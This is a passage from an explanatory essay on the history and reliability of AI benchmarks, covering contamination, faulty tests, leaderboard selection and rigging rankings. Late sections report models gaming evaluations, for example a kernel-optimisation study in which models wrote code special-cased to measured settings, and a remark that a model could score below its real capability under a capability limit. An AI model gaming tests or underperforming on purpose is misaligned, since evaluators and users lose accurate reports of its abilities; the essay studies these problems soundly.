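*AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) traces shared tests to the early 1960s, when several American laboratories were trying to make computers read handwriting. Two researchers at Bell Labs asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, put the 1,800 characters on punch cards and sent copies to anyone who asked. One method that had scored 78.4 per cent in its inventors' own trials scored 19.6 per cent on the Bell Labs characters. One of its inventors later fitted his program to the writing of 40 of the 50 people and tested it on the other ten, probably the first time anyone had split a data set this way.

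Shared tests spread when the US government began to insist on them. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, had paid for AI projects in the 1960s that fell far short of their promises, and funders had stopped trusting the field. In 1986 Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, started a speech-recognition programme in which every team worked on the same task with the same training data. A separate government body, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, prepared the recordings and scored the results. Researchers call this the common task method.

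Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe TIMIT, one of the first of these collections, in *Datasets*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning. TIMIT came out on CD-ROM in 1988 and contained recordings of 630 American speakers reading ten sentences each, divided into one part for training and another for testing. Most of the speakers worked for Texas Instruments, and 70 per cent were men.

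Funders could now follow progress without relying on the researchers' word. The researchers liked the tests less, and one compared them to "being in first grade again". But teams that had objected to two official tests a year were soon testing their own systems every hour.

### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10 per cent more accurately than its own system. It released about 100 million ratings, covering 480,189 customers and 17,770 films, and kept about three million secret. It used half of the secret ratings to rank teams publicly during the contest and the other half only to choose the winner. Over nearly three years, 5,169 teams sent in 44,014 entries.

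The winning entry combined 104 algorithms, and Netflix never put it into service. Orr and Kang report that the company did not think the extra accuracy justified the engineering work. Netflix had also started streaming films in 2007, so it could see what customers watched, which mattered more to it than how they would rate a DVD.

The Netflix contest was still useful because its ranking convinced the field that matrix factorisation beat older methods. Matrix factorisation describes each customer and each film by a short list of numbers, and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. Researchers had proposed it for film recommendations by 1998, but had not convinced the field.

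### From photographs to question sets

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs from the web. About 49,000 online workers in 167 countries checked the labels. From 2010 to 2017 its creators ran a yearly contest in which models sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The winning entries did much to start the boom in neural networks, the type of model behind most current AI.

Researchers then wrote broader tests because the same language model can attempt almost any task that a user can put into words. Developers train these models to predict the next piece of text in huge collections of writing, mostly from the web. One of the best known of the broader tests, MMLU, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. When Google launched its Gemini models, it gave results on more than 50 benchmarks and reported the first score above the human level on MMLU.

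By then, researchers justified a new method mainly by showing that it beat the best earlier score, a practice that *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls the "iron rule" of machine learning.

### Why a held-out test should wear out

A held-out test consists of examples that builders cannot see or train on. In the simplest case, a researcher collects examples, sets some aside at random and trains a model on the rest. The researcher then runs the model on the examples set aside and counts its mistakes.

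Researchers want to know a model's error rate on all future examples of the same kind, which nobody can measure. The error rate on a test is usually a good estimate of it, because the test items are a random sample that was not used in developing the model. With 10,000 items, the measured accuracy will be within about one percentage point of the true accuracy 95 times in 100.

This guarantee applies to a model that its builder fixed before seeing any score. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that when a team changes its model in response to a score, the model comes to depend on the test items and the guarantee no longer holds. The score may then keep rising without any improvement in real performance.

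A contestant can exploit this without reading the questions. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and the contestant submits 1,000 sets of random answers. Each scores close to 50 per cent, and the luckiest gets just under 52. The contestant reverses every answer in the sets that scored below half, then answers each question by majority vote of the 1,000 sets. This combined entry will score about 60 per cent, because it pools the small amount of information that each score gave about the right answers. On new questions, the same method of guessing would get only 50 per cent.

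Honest builders do something similar, more slowly, whenever they keep the changes that raised their score and drop the rest. Statistics textbooks have warned against this since at least 1973, and one recommends keeping the test data in a "vault" until the work is finished. Researchers have largely ignored the advice and often run tens of thousands of evaluations on a popular test set. Most of them tuned their ImageNet models on a set of images whose labels were public, so for them the test was not secret.

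### ImageNet rebuilt in 2019

To find out how much damage this had done, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of tiny images. They drew photographs from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could, and tested a decade's worth of models on the new sets.

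Every model's accuracy fell, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet drop was equivalent to losing about five years of progress. But the models' ranking hardly changed.

| Model | Original ImageNet test | New test | Rank, original and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 and 3 |
| NASNet Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 and 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 and 21 |
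| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 and 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 and 64 |

The newest models lost the least accuracy on the new tests. Each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. For CIFAR-10, the gain was about 1.7 points. If builders had been fitting their models to the old tests, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning.

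Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They had recorded what share of workers agreed that each photograph belonged in its category, and used those shares to build three versions of the new ImageNet test. Compared with the original test, models scored on average 2.1 points higher on the version with the most agreement and 11.8 points lower on the version that best matched the original level of agreement. All the photographs had correct labels, so a detail of how researchers chose them could move the average score by 14 points.

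Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found that the matching was flawed. The measure of agreement for each photograph came from a small number of workers, so it was noisy, and matching on it let in photographs that were harder than they seemed. After they corrected for this, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points lost remained unexplained. If their correction is right, that remainder is an upper estimate of the harm from reuse, because other small differences between the tests may also have contributed.

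The experiment could not rule out that tuning had inflated all the scores by the same amount, since that would have left the order unchanged and would not have made the newest models' scores fall further. But *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs and colleagues, also found little sign that contestants had fitted their entries to the public test when it compared public and final rankings in more than 100 contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions.

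Nobody is sure why. One possibility is that researchers, who tend to publish only clear improvements, were accidentally following a rule similar to the one in *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015). Under that rule, a ranking announces a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Blum and Hardt proved that such a ranking stays accurate even when contestants adapt to it, because contestants learn almost nothing about the test from most attempts. Another possibility is that the models were too similar for tuning to find ones that did well only on the test. Recht and colleagues had little evidence to choose between the two explanations.

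### School mathematics rewritten in 2024

Language models brought a more direct danger because their training data includes much of the public web, where benchmark questions and answers also appear. Researchers use the term "contamination" when training data contains test items or close copies of them.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, looked for its effects in GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Their employer, the data company Scale AI, paid people about $180,000 to write and check GSM1k, a matching set of 1,205 problems that the team kept private. The writers used no language models, and the team matched the new problems to the old ones in number of steps and size of answer.

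People could barely tell the two sets apart. Shown four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes they solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
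| Math-Shepherd (Mistral 7B) | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| Phi-3 Medium (128k) | 86.9% | 82.5% | −4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

Scores on the new problems fell for Phi and Mistral models of almost every size, while those of the leading models of the time fell little or not at all. Even the models with large drops could still solve many of the new problems. Phi-2's score fell by about six points, but it still solved half of them, nearly as many as a model with over 25 times as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

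Contamination explains only part of this. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of the old problems, a sign that they had been trained on it, tended to lose more, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest losses without this sign. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some builders trained on similar problems, or picked the version of a model that did best on GSM8k. They think the leading models avoided large losses mainly because they were good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Mistral Large supports this, since Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for its largest model alone.

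The losses of individual models are less certain than the pattern across families. When the team changed the worked examples and answer format in the prompt, the loss for Llama 3 8B Instruct shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3. One DeepSeek model's score on GSM8k rose from 18.7 per cent to 76 per cent, presumably because the scoring program had been rejecting correct answers in the wrong format.

Unlike the rebuilt ImageNet test, the new problems changed some comparisons a buyer might care about. Math-Shepherd scored 2.4 points higher than Claude 3 Opus on the public problems but 7 points lower on the private ones.

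### Hardt's case for benchmarks as rankings

Moritz Hardt, who helped design the Ladder, has made the fullest argument that benchmarks succeeded despite their flaws. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where he works, he accepts most of the standard complaints about them, including that they encourage gaming. By the usual theory, he writes, "They shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." His book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026) examines why they worked.

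His answer depends on separating scores from rankings. A model's accuracy on one data set is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even a similar one, but the ranking of models carries over much better. Researchers tested this with ImageNot, a data set of noisy web images that they made the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

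Rankings can still mislead if researchers tune a new method more carefully than its rivals. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a review of 107 papers on evaluation, found little harm from test reuse but many unfair comparisons. In film recommendation, for example, well-tuned matrix factorisation beat all the newer methods in the studies reviewed.

Hardt thinks language models weaken his own result. In the ImageNet era every team trained on the same images, so a better score meant a better method. Developers of language models choose their own training data, so one model may have had more practice than another at the kind of question on the test. This makes the ranking hard to interpret, though Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, stress that it is not cheating, because the developer need not have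 used any actual test items.

One remedy is to give every model the same extra training before the test. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports a trial with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Without the extra training, the average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.52 on Kendall's tau, a scale on which 1 means identical order. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better 76 per cent of the time. With the extra training, tau rose to 0.76, or agreement 88 per cent of the time. This is a better way to find the most promising model to develop further, but someone who plans to use a model as it comes needs to know how it performs without the extra training.

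Hardt also sees a problem in combining many tasks into one ranking, as broad question sets do. Adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order at the top, much as a minor candidate can change the result of an election. As models overtake the people who write and mark the tests, fewer people can judge the models' answers. Using other models as judges helps little, because they favour their own answers. When the judge is no better than the model under test, even the best statistical correction can reduce the human marking needed by at most half.

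In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) argue for treating a test as compromised once anyone has put it online or sent it to a model over a network, and for replacing fixed benchmarks with a steady supply of new tasks. Most of these researchers work for Kaggle, which runs contests with new tasks, but they also report that every major language model they tried knew the contents of Kaggle's standard test sets in detail.

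### Whether a test can stand for general ability

All of this concerns whether a test ranks models reliably. In 2021, Raji, Bender and colleagues asked what such a ranking measures, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. Their title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum has a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall and a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

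Some researchers argue that no finite set of test items can represent an ability as open-ended as "visual understanding" or "language understanding". The common task method began with narrow jobs such as transcribing speech, where researchers could compare the test with the job. General understanding has no definite job to compare a test with, and researchers build the tests from whatever material is easy to get. One of ImageNet's creators called it an attempt to "map the entire world of objects". Of the 1,000 categories in the ImageNet contest, 118 are breeds of dog and only three are kinds of people: groom, baseball player and scuba diver.

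Raji and colleagues do not deny that benchmarks are useful, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* argues that the case against benchmarks and the practical case for them are both correct. That seems right for ImageNet. Its rankings helped researchers find better designs for recognising images, and its 1,000 categories did not need to cover the visible world for that.

The two views are harder to reconcile for language models, because developers present scores on broad question sets as evidence of general ability. If each of the 24 benchmarks measured the same general ability well, their rankings should have agreed closely from the start. The rankings agreed more closely after equal practice, which suggests that differences in preparation caused much of the disagreement and favours Hardt. But close agreement would not fully answer Raji and colleagues, since 24 tests built from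 similar convenient material could all leave out the same things.

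## How current AI systems are tuned to benchmarks

A benchmark can influence an AI system at several points in its development. Test answers can leak into the training data. Developers can train on tasks that resemble the test, or build several versions of a model and publish the one that scores best. They can also have a model rewrite a program repeatedly, keeping each version that scores higher. Researchers reported examples of each in 2025 and 2026, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

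### Test answers in the training data

SWE-bench is a set of programming tasks from 12 public software projects. For each task, a model receives a description of a real problem and the code from before the fix. The model changes the code and passes if the result gets through hidden tests. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure for new models.

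In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as one reason. The company had its GPT-5 model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5 had the correct answers, so another model checked that it had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced details of some tasks that they must have seen in training. Gemini 3 Flash was given little more than a task's number and produced the exact change that the project's programmers had made.

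The other reason was faulty tests. Engineers examined 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

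These faults mean that contamination helps a model more, because a model that has memorised the original fix can also reproduce the hidden name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning included the software release that had introduced the option the tests needed. About 82 of the 500 tasks are faulty, so a model that had not seen the original fixes would have been unlikely to score much above 84 per cent, and the best score was already 80.9 per cent.

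OpenAI did not estimate how many points the leaks had added. Models that had seen a task were more likely to solve it, but they might have solved some of those tasks anyway. As with the school mathematics problems of 2024, showing that contamination exists is easier than measuring its effect.

Test makers can respond by hiding their tasks or replacing them often. OpenAI recommends putting test files behind passwords and filtering out training data that contains the marker text some test makers include in their files. It also favours having experts write tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the answers. The benchmark LiveBench draws its questions from recent sources, which models are less likely to have seen. Private tests are expensive, and outsiders cannot check them for the kind of faults OpenAI's engineers found.

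### How many test sets a developer would need

Many rankings combine scores from dozens of test sets. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of these sets a developer would have to train on to put a chosen model first. They used a method from the study of elections, treating each test set as a voter, each model as a candidate, and training on a test set as bribing a voter to rank one candidate first.

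The number of test sets a model must be trained on to top a ranking depends on how the ranking combines the scores. Suppose a ranking averages scores from 57 test sets and a model's average is 5 points behind the leader's. The model needs 5 × 57, or 285, more points in total to catch up. If training on a test set adds 40 points to the model's score on each of its weakest sets, training on eight of them is enough to pass the leader.

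A ranking by mean win rate instead takes the share of models that a given model matches or beats on each test set, then averages those shares. A large gain on one set helps only to the extent that it moves the model past others on that set, so a developer has to train on many more sets.

Gordienko and colleagues did the calculation for every model on two rankings. The table shows how many sets the median model would need. Under pairwise majority, a model comes first if it matches or beats each rival on at least half the sets.

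| How the ranking combines scores | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Models already near the top of a ranking need less training on the benchmark's subjects to come first. When models are ranked by average score, three of the 22 on the MMLU ranking could have come first by training on five subjects or fewer. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 1 per cent of the models could have done so.

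The calculation assumes that a model gets full marks on every set it trains on, which makes cheating look easier than it is. It also assumes that scores on the other sets stay the same, although training on one subject might help or harm the rest. Adding weak models can also change the order at the top of a ranking by mean win rate, a weakness Hardt described. Partly for this reason, Stanford's HELM benchmarks used average scores for a new ranking in 2025.

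A better scoring rule protects mainly against a developer who trains on a few chosen sets. It does little if the whole collection has leaked into the training data.

### Choosing among private versions

Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. LMArena turns the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64 per cent of the votes between them.

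LMArena also let developers test unreleased models under false names and see the results privately. A developer could then publish only the best version's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google in data collected from the site between January and March 2025.

Testing many versions of a model and keeping the highest score can raise that score through luck alone. The scores in the study had margins of error of about 20 points either way, or a standard error of about 10. If a company submitted 27 identical copies of a model, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Real versions differ, so the company would also learn which one voters liked best.

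Singh and colleagues tried this on the site. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the scores of the identical copies were within the margin of error. That is true, but a company that publishes only its highest score takes advantage of that error.

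The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation but reported its result inconsistently. In one passage they give a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, and in another about 50 points from twenty. LMArena objected that the result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would disappear as new votes came in.

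The smaller figure seems to leave out part of the benefit. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, describes a test in which the submissions were identical, so any gain came from luck. If versions really differ, the advantage of choosing the most popular one remains however many new votes are added. LMArena considers this good because it helps developers find their best models. Its value depends on how well visitors' votes reflect what people need from a model in regular use.

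Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several members of Singh's team worked for Cohere, whose models compete on LMArena, and LMArena depends on developers to supply models.

A more serious problem in the Llama 4 case was that people were voting on a model the public could not download, so new votes would not have corrected the ranking. According to Skila AI, a news site, Meta submitted an experimental version of its Maverick model that it had tuned for conversation, and this version reached second place. The model Meta released to the public ranked 32nd.

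Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports his explanation that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was starting his own company and had other complaints about Meta, but his account fits the difference in rankings.

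The site, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Its policy of 30 April 2026, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a developer who wants a score for a model before its public release to confirm in writing that the released model will be identical to the one tested. If they differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can test the public version. It also marks scores from private testing as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model.

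These rules deal with the Maverick problem and most of the luck. Developers can still test private versions with no fixed limit on the number, and Arena does not publish the scores of those they drop. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to set a limit, suggesting three versions at a time, and to publish every score.

### Practice on tasks like the test

Chatbot Arena also gave some companies a lot of data to practise on, because developers who connect a model to the site receive the questions that visitors ask it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of the site's data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights received 29.7 per cent between them.

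To see how much such data could help, the team trained versions of one model on the same amount of material but varied the share that came from the site. They then tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of questions of the same kind. Raising the share from nothing to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but brought little benefit on other tasks.

LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment therefore cannot show how far a model would rise on the live ranking. But it found a large gain on one test and little elsewhere, which is what test-specific tuning should produce.

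The evidence for such tuning on SWE-bench is weaker. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) mentions a common suspicion that developers choose training examples very similar to SWE-bench tasks. This is hard to check because the leading companies don't publish their training data.

It is hard to separate practice from other causes of rising scores, as SWE-bench's replacement shows. When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's own checks had found less contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. On the 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

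OpenAI's figures suggest that 80.3 per cent was too high to have come from honest work alone. Its agent-assisted review judged 27.4 per cent of the tasks to be broken. About 4 per cent of all tasks were judged broken because their tests were too weak, which makes them easier to pass. The other 23 per cent or so had faults that make them harder to pass, such as overly strict tests or missing instructions. A model that failed all of those and passed everything else would score about 77 per cent. The reviewers' own labels give a similar figure, about 75 per cent.

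If the labels are right, the best model must therefore have passed some unfairly hard tasks. It may have guessed the hidden requirements, since strict tests don't reject every correct answer. It may also have seen the solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, had already dropped the test because some models copied answers from the projects' records of past changes.

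Faults of this size cannot explain a 57-point rise. Most of it must have come from better programming, practice on similar tasks or access to the answers, but the scores don't show how much each contributed.

### Programs that special-case the test

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) studied what happens when a model repeatedly revises a program to raise its measured score. The programs were kernels, small pieces of code that run on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does many calculations at once. The study tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on 22 tasks, ten from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography.

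Each run began with a working but slow program. The model proposed a new version, and Gallego's software checked its answers and timed it on a few settings, such as particular problem sizes. If the new version scored higher, it replaced the old one. The model then received detailed results for each setting and tried again, for 10 to 15 rounds. The score was based on how close the program came to the chip's maximum speed, averaged over the measured settings, and fell to zero if any answer was wrong.

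Each task also had a held-out setting, which the software used only once, after the last round. This setting could be a new size, a different set of mathematical parameters or data with a different pattern. The instructions were to write a program that would work on any setting, and they did not encourage the models to game the test.

Across 65 runs, the models produced 53 programs that were at least 5 per cent faster than the original on the measured settings. Sixteen of these (30 per cent) failed the held-out check because they gave wrong answers or were less than 5 per cent faster there.

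| Task | Model | Speed on measured settings (original = 1) | Speed on held-out setting | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumcheck round | Opus 4.7 | 8.14 | 0.90 | Fast code only for the measured case |
| 3D Fourier transform | GPT-5.5 | 2.95 | 0.23 | Fast code only for the measured sizes |
| Carry-less multiplication | Opus 4.7 | 2.10 | 0.34 | A rewritten routine slowed down when the program used it more often |
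| LogUp lookup | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5 | Wrong answers | A wrong constant in code that never ran during the search |
| Bucket sorting | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87 | 1.02 | A method that suited only evenly spread data |

Nine of the sixteen had fast code for the measured settings but not for the others. Two gave wrong answers on settings the search had not covered, and three relied on a method that suited only the measured data or sizes. In the remaining two, the original program was already close to the chip's limit on the held-out setting, so there was little room to improve.

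The models' explanations show that some of this was deliberate, in the sense that the models identified the measured settings and wrote code for them. Opus 4.7 described its special code for the sumcheck task as for "the benchmark case". But its notes on carry-less multiplication never mentioned the held-out mode, and the program had no special branch. The search had kept a change that helped on the measured settings.

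The 30 per cent rate also omits four programs that passed the check because they contained special code for the held-out setting, which three of the task descriptions had revealed by mistake. If we add these four and exclude the two with no room to improve, 18 of the 53 programs, about a third, were tuned to the settings that the models had seen or read about.

Gallego ran those three tasks again, with and without the revealing text. Without it, all four pieces of special code disappeared. The overall pass rate hardly changed, but on the held-out setting one GPT-5.5 program went from 2.31 times the original speed to 0.68 times.

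Code specialized for particular settings is not always a fault. On one task, Opus 4.7 wrote a separate branch for each of the three announced settings and tuned them all equally, and the program passed the held-out check. If users needed only the measured settings, the failed programs would work well for them too. But the instructions asked for general programs, and the score alone did not show that some were slower than the original at other settings.

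Gallego also proved a limit on how far a score can be trusted after a search like this. Let B be the range of possible scores, N the number of measured settings and k the amount of feedback in bits, where one bit is a yes-or-no answer. If the settings are a random sample of those that matter, then with probability 1 − β no program's measured score exceeds its true average by more than

r = B × √[((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) ÷ 2N].

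With ten rounds, three settings and a 5 per cent chance of error, r is 1.33 times B even if the model learns only whether each new version beat the last. That is more than the whole range of scores, so the guarantee is useless. Reducing r to a tenth of the range would take about 530 settings, or about 67,000 with the detailed feedback that the models actually received. A separate held-out check would need far fewer settings.

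A good check needs a setting that the model cannot predict. Some programs had special code for sizes that were powers of two, and the check detected them by using sizes such as 1,536 instead. A good check must also measure both speed and correctness, since most of the failed programs gave the right answers slowly.

The study used one type of chip and ran each model once on each task, so the 30 per cent figure is rough. When Gallego repeated three of the Opus runs, one gave the same result, one failed the held-out check again with different special code, and one did not find a faster program. The other 37 programs passed the check, and some were many times faster on the held-out setting.

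### Code that passes and code that people would use

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, compared SWE-bench Verified with the judgement of the people who maintain the software. METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 changes written by AI models and decide whether they would accept each one. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

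The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68 per cent of these, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 68 per cent. An approval rate of 34 per cent, for example, would become 50 per cent.

On average, the adjusted rate was 24 points lower than the automatic test score. About half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted, even after the adjustment. Some broke other code or failed to solve the problem, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

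The automatic tests rejected some good work, as OpenAI's engineers found, and passed much that METR's maintainers rejected. METR found a valid solution among those the tests rejected for only one of 27 tasks. OpenAI deliberately examined tasks that were hard for a model, so its much higher rate of faulty tests does not apply to the whole benchmark.

METR's result is good evidence that the scores overstated how useful the models' first attempts were. It is weaker evidence about tuning, because code can pass a test and still be unsuitable even if nobody has trained for the test. If tuning caused the gap, one might expect the gap to grow as developers kept working on the benchmark. METR found that approval rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was uncertain and shrank when METR counted only the models that were the best of their time.

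METR warned against treating the gap as a limit on what models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer normally revises a change after review. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and later ones may do better.

### What carried over from training

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared different ways of training older Claude models to behave well. One test put a model in fictional dilemmas and counted how often it misbehaved. Training on similar dilemmas improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

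Broader training worked better. The researchers trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, although the training looked quite different from the test. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped. These experiments are stronger evidence about tuning than METR's comparison because the researchers controlled what the models trained on, but they cover only one company's older models and one kind of behaviour.

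*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested the limits of five models' programming skill with 80 problems to solve in common languages and in five obscure ones. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. In the obscure languages, no model solved more than 11.2 per cent, even with the manual in the prompt and several attempts.

Python has more than 300 times as many public projects as the best known of these languages, and over 60,000 times as many as the rarest, so the models had far less code in these languages to learn from. But the languages are also difficult by design. One uses only eight symbols, and another only spaces, tabs and line breaks. Most human programmers would struggle with them too, so the low scores are weak evidence that the models' skill in Python comes from tuning to benchmarks.

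### Gains that held outside the tests

Mathematics provides the best evidence that benchmark gains can be real. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems managed by the research organisation Epoch AI. When its hardest level, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved.

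There was some reason to distrust high scores on FrontierMath. Branford and Kraft note that OpenAI paid for the benchmark's creation, that both sides kept this secret until OpenAI announced a model that scored highly on it, and that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

Testing models on unsolved problems does not depend on such promises, because no developer can train a model on an answer that nobody has found. Mathematicians can check a proof whoever produced it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

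By July, Anthropic's model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample was very quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

A few famous successes could still mislead, because companies can choose which results to announce. In October OpenAI posted solutions or progress on 372 problems. Its model had attempted about 4,000, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). That is a success rate of about 9 per cent on problems outside any benchmark, mostly from a single prompt. It is far below 97.6 per cent, but these were open research questions, while every FrontierMath problem has a known answer.

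These results make it very unlikely that the rise in scores came mainly from memorisation or narrow practice, though they don't prove that work on FrontierMath caused the progress. Mathematics may also be an unusually favourable case because a proof is either valid or not, whereas METR's maintainers were judging qualities such as clear code, which an automatic test can easily miss.

Even a genuine rise in scores eventually makes a test less useful. Once scores reached 97.6 per cent, Tier 4 could no longer separate the best models, and Epoch AI declared it saturated. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which were highly saturated. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9 per cent were already highly saturated, compared with 54.5 per cent of those more than five years old.

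*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) advises test makers to aim for a starting score between 0.1 and 10 per cent. It also relays a suggestion from Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, to write questions so hard that a model three times as good as today's would still score zero. Tier 4 started within the recommended range and lasted fourteen months.

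## Capability measures used as limits

Developers normally want a high score on a benchmark, but in November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed using a measure of capability as a limit that developers would agree not to exceed.

Using a capability measure as a limit reverses what a developer gains from its flaws. When the aim is a high score, tuning can raise the score without improving the model. Under a limit, a developer who still wants a better product can improve the model in ways the measure does not register, or make it score below its real capability. If a test leaves out some abilities, a ranking based on it is incomplete, but a limit based on it leaves developers free to expand those abilities. Hiding the test items also helps less under a limit, because a model cannot easily do well on a hidden test without the ability it measures, but can do badly even with that ability. The judges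 at Rainhill could check the weight limit with a weighing machine, but AI developers have no agreed way to measure capability.

### What perplexity measures

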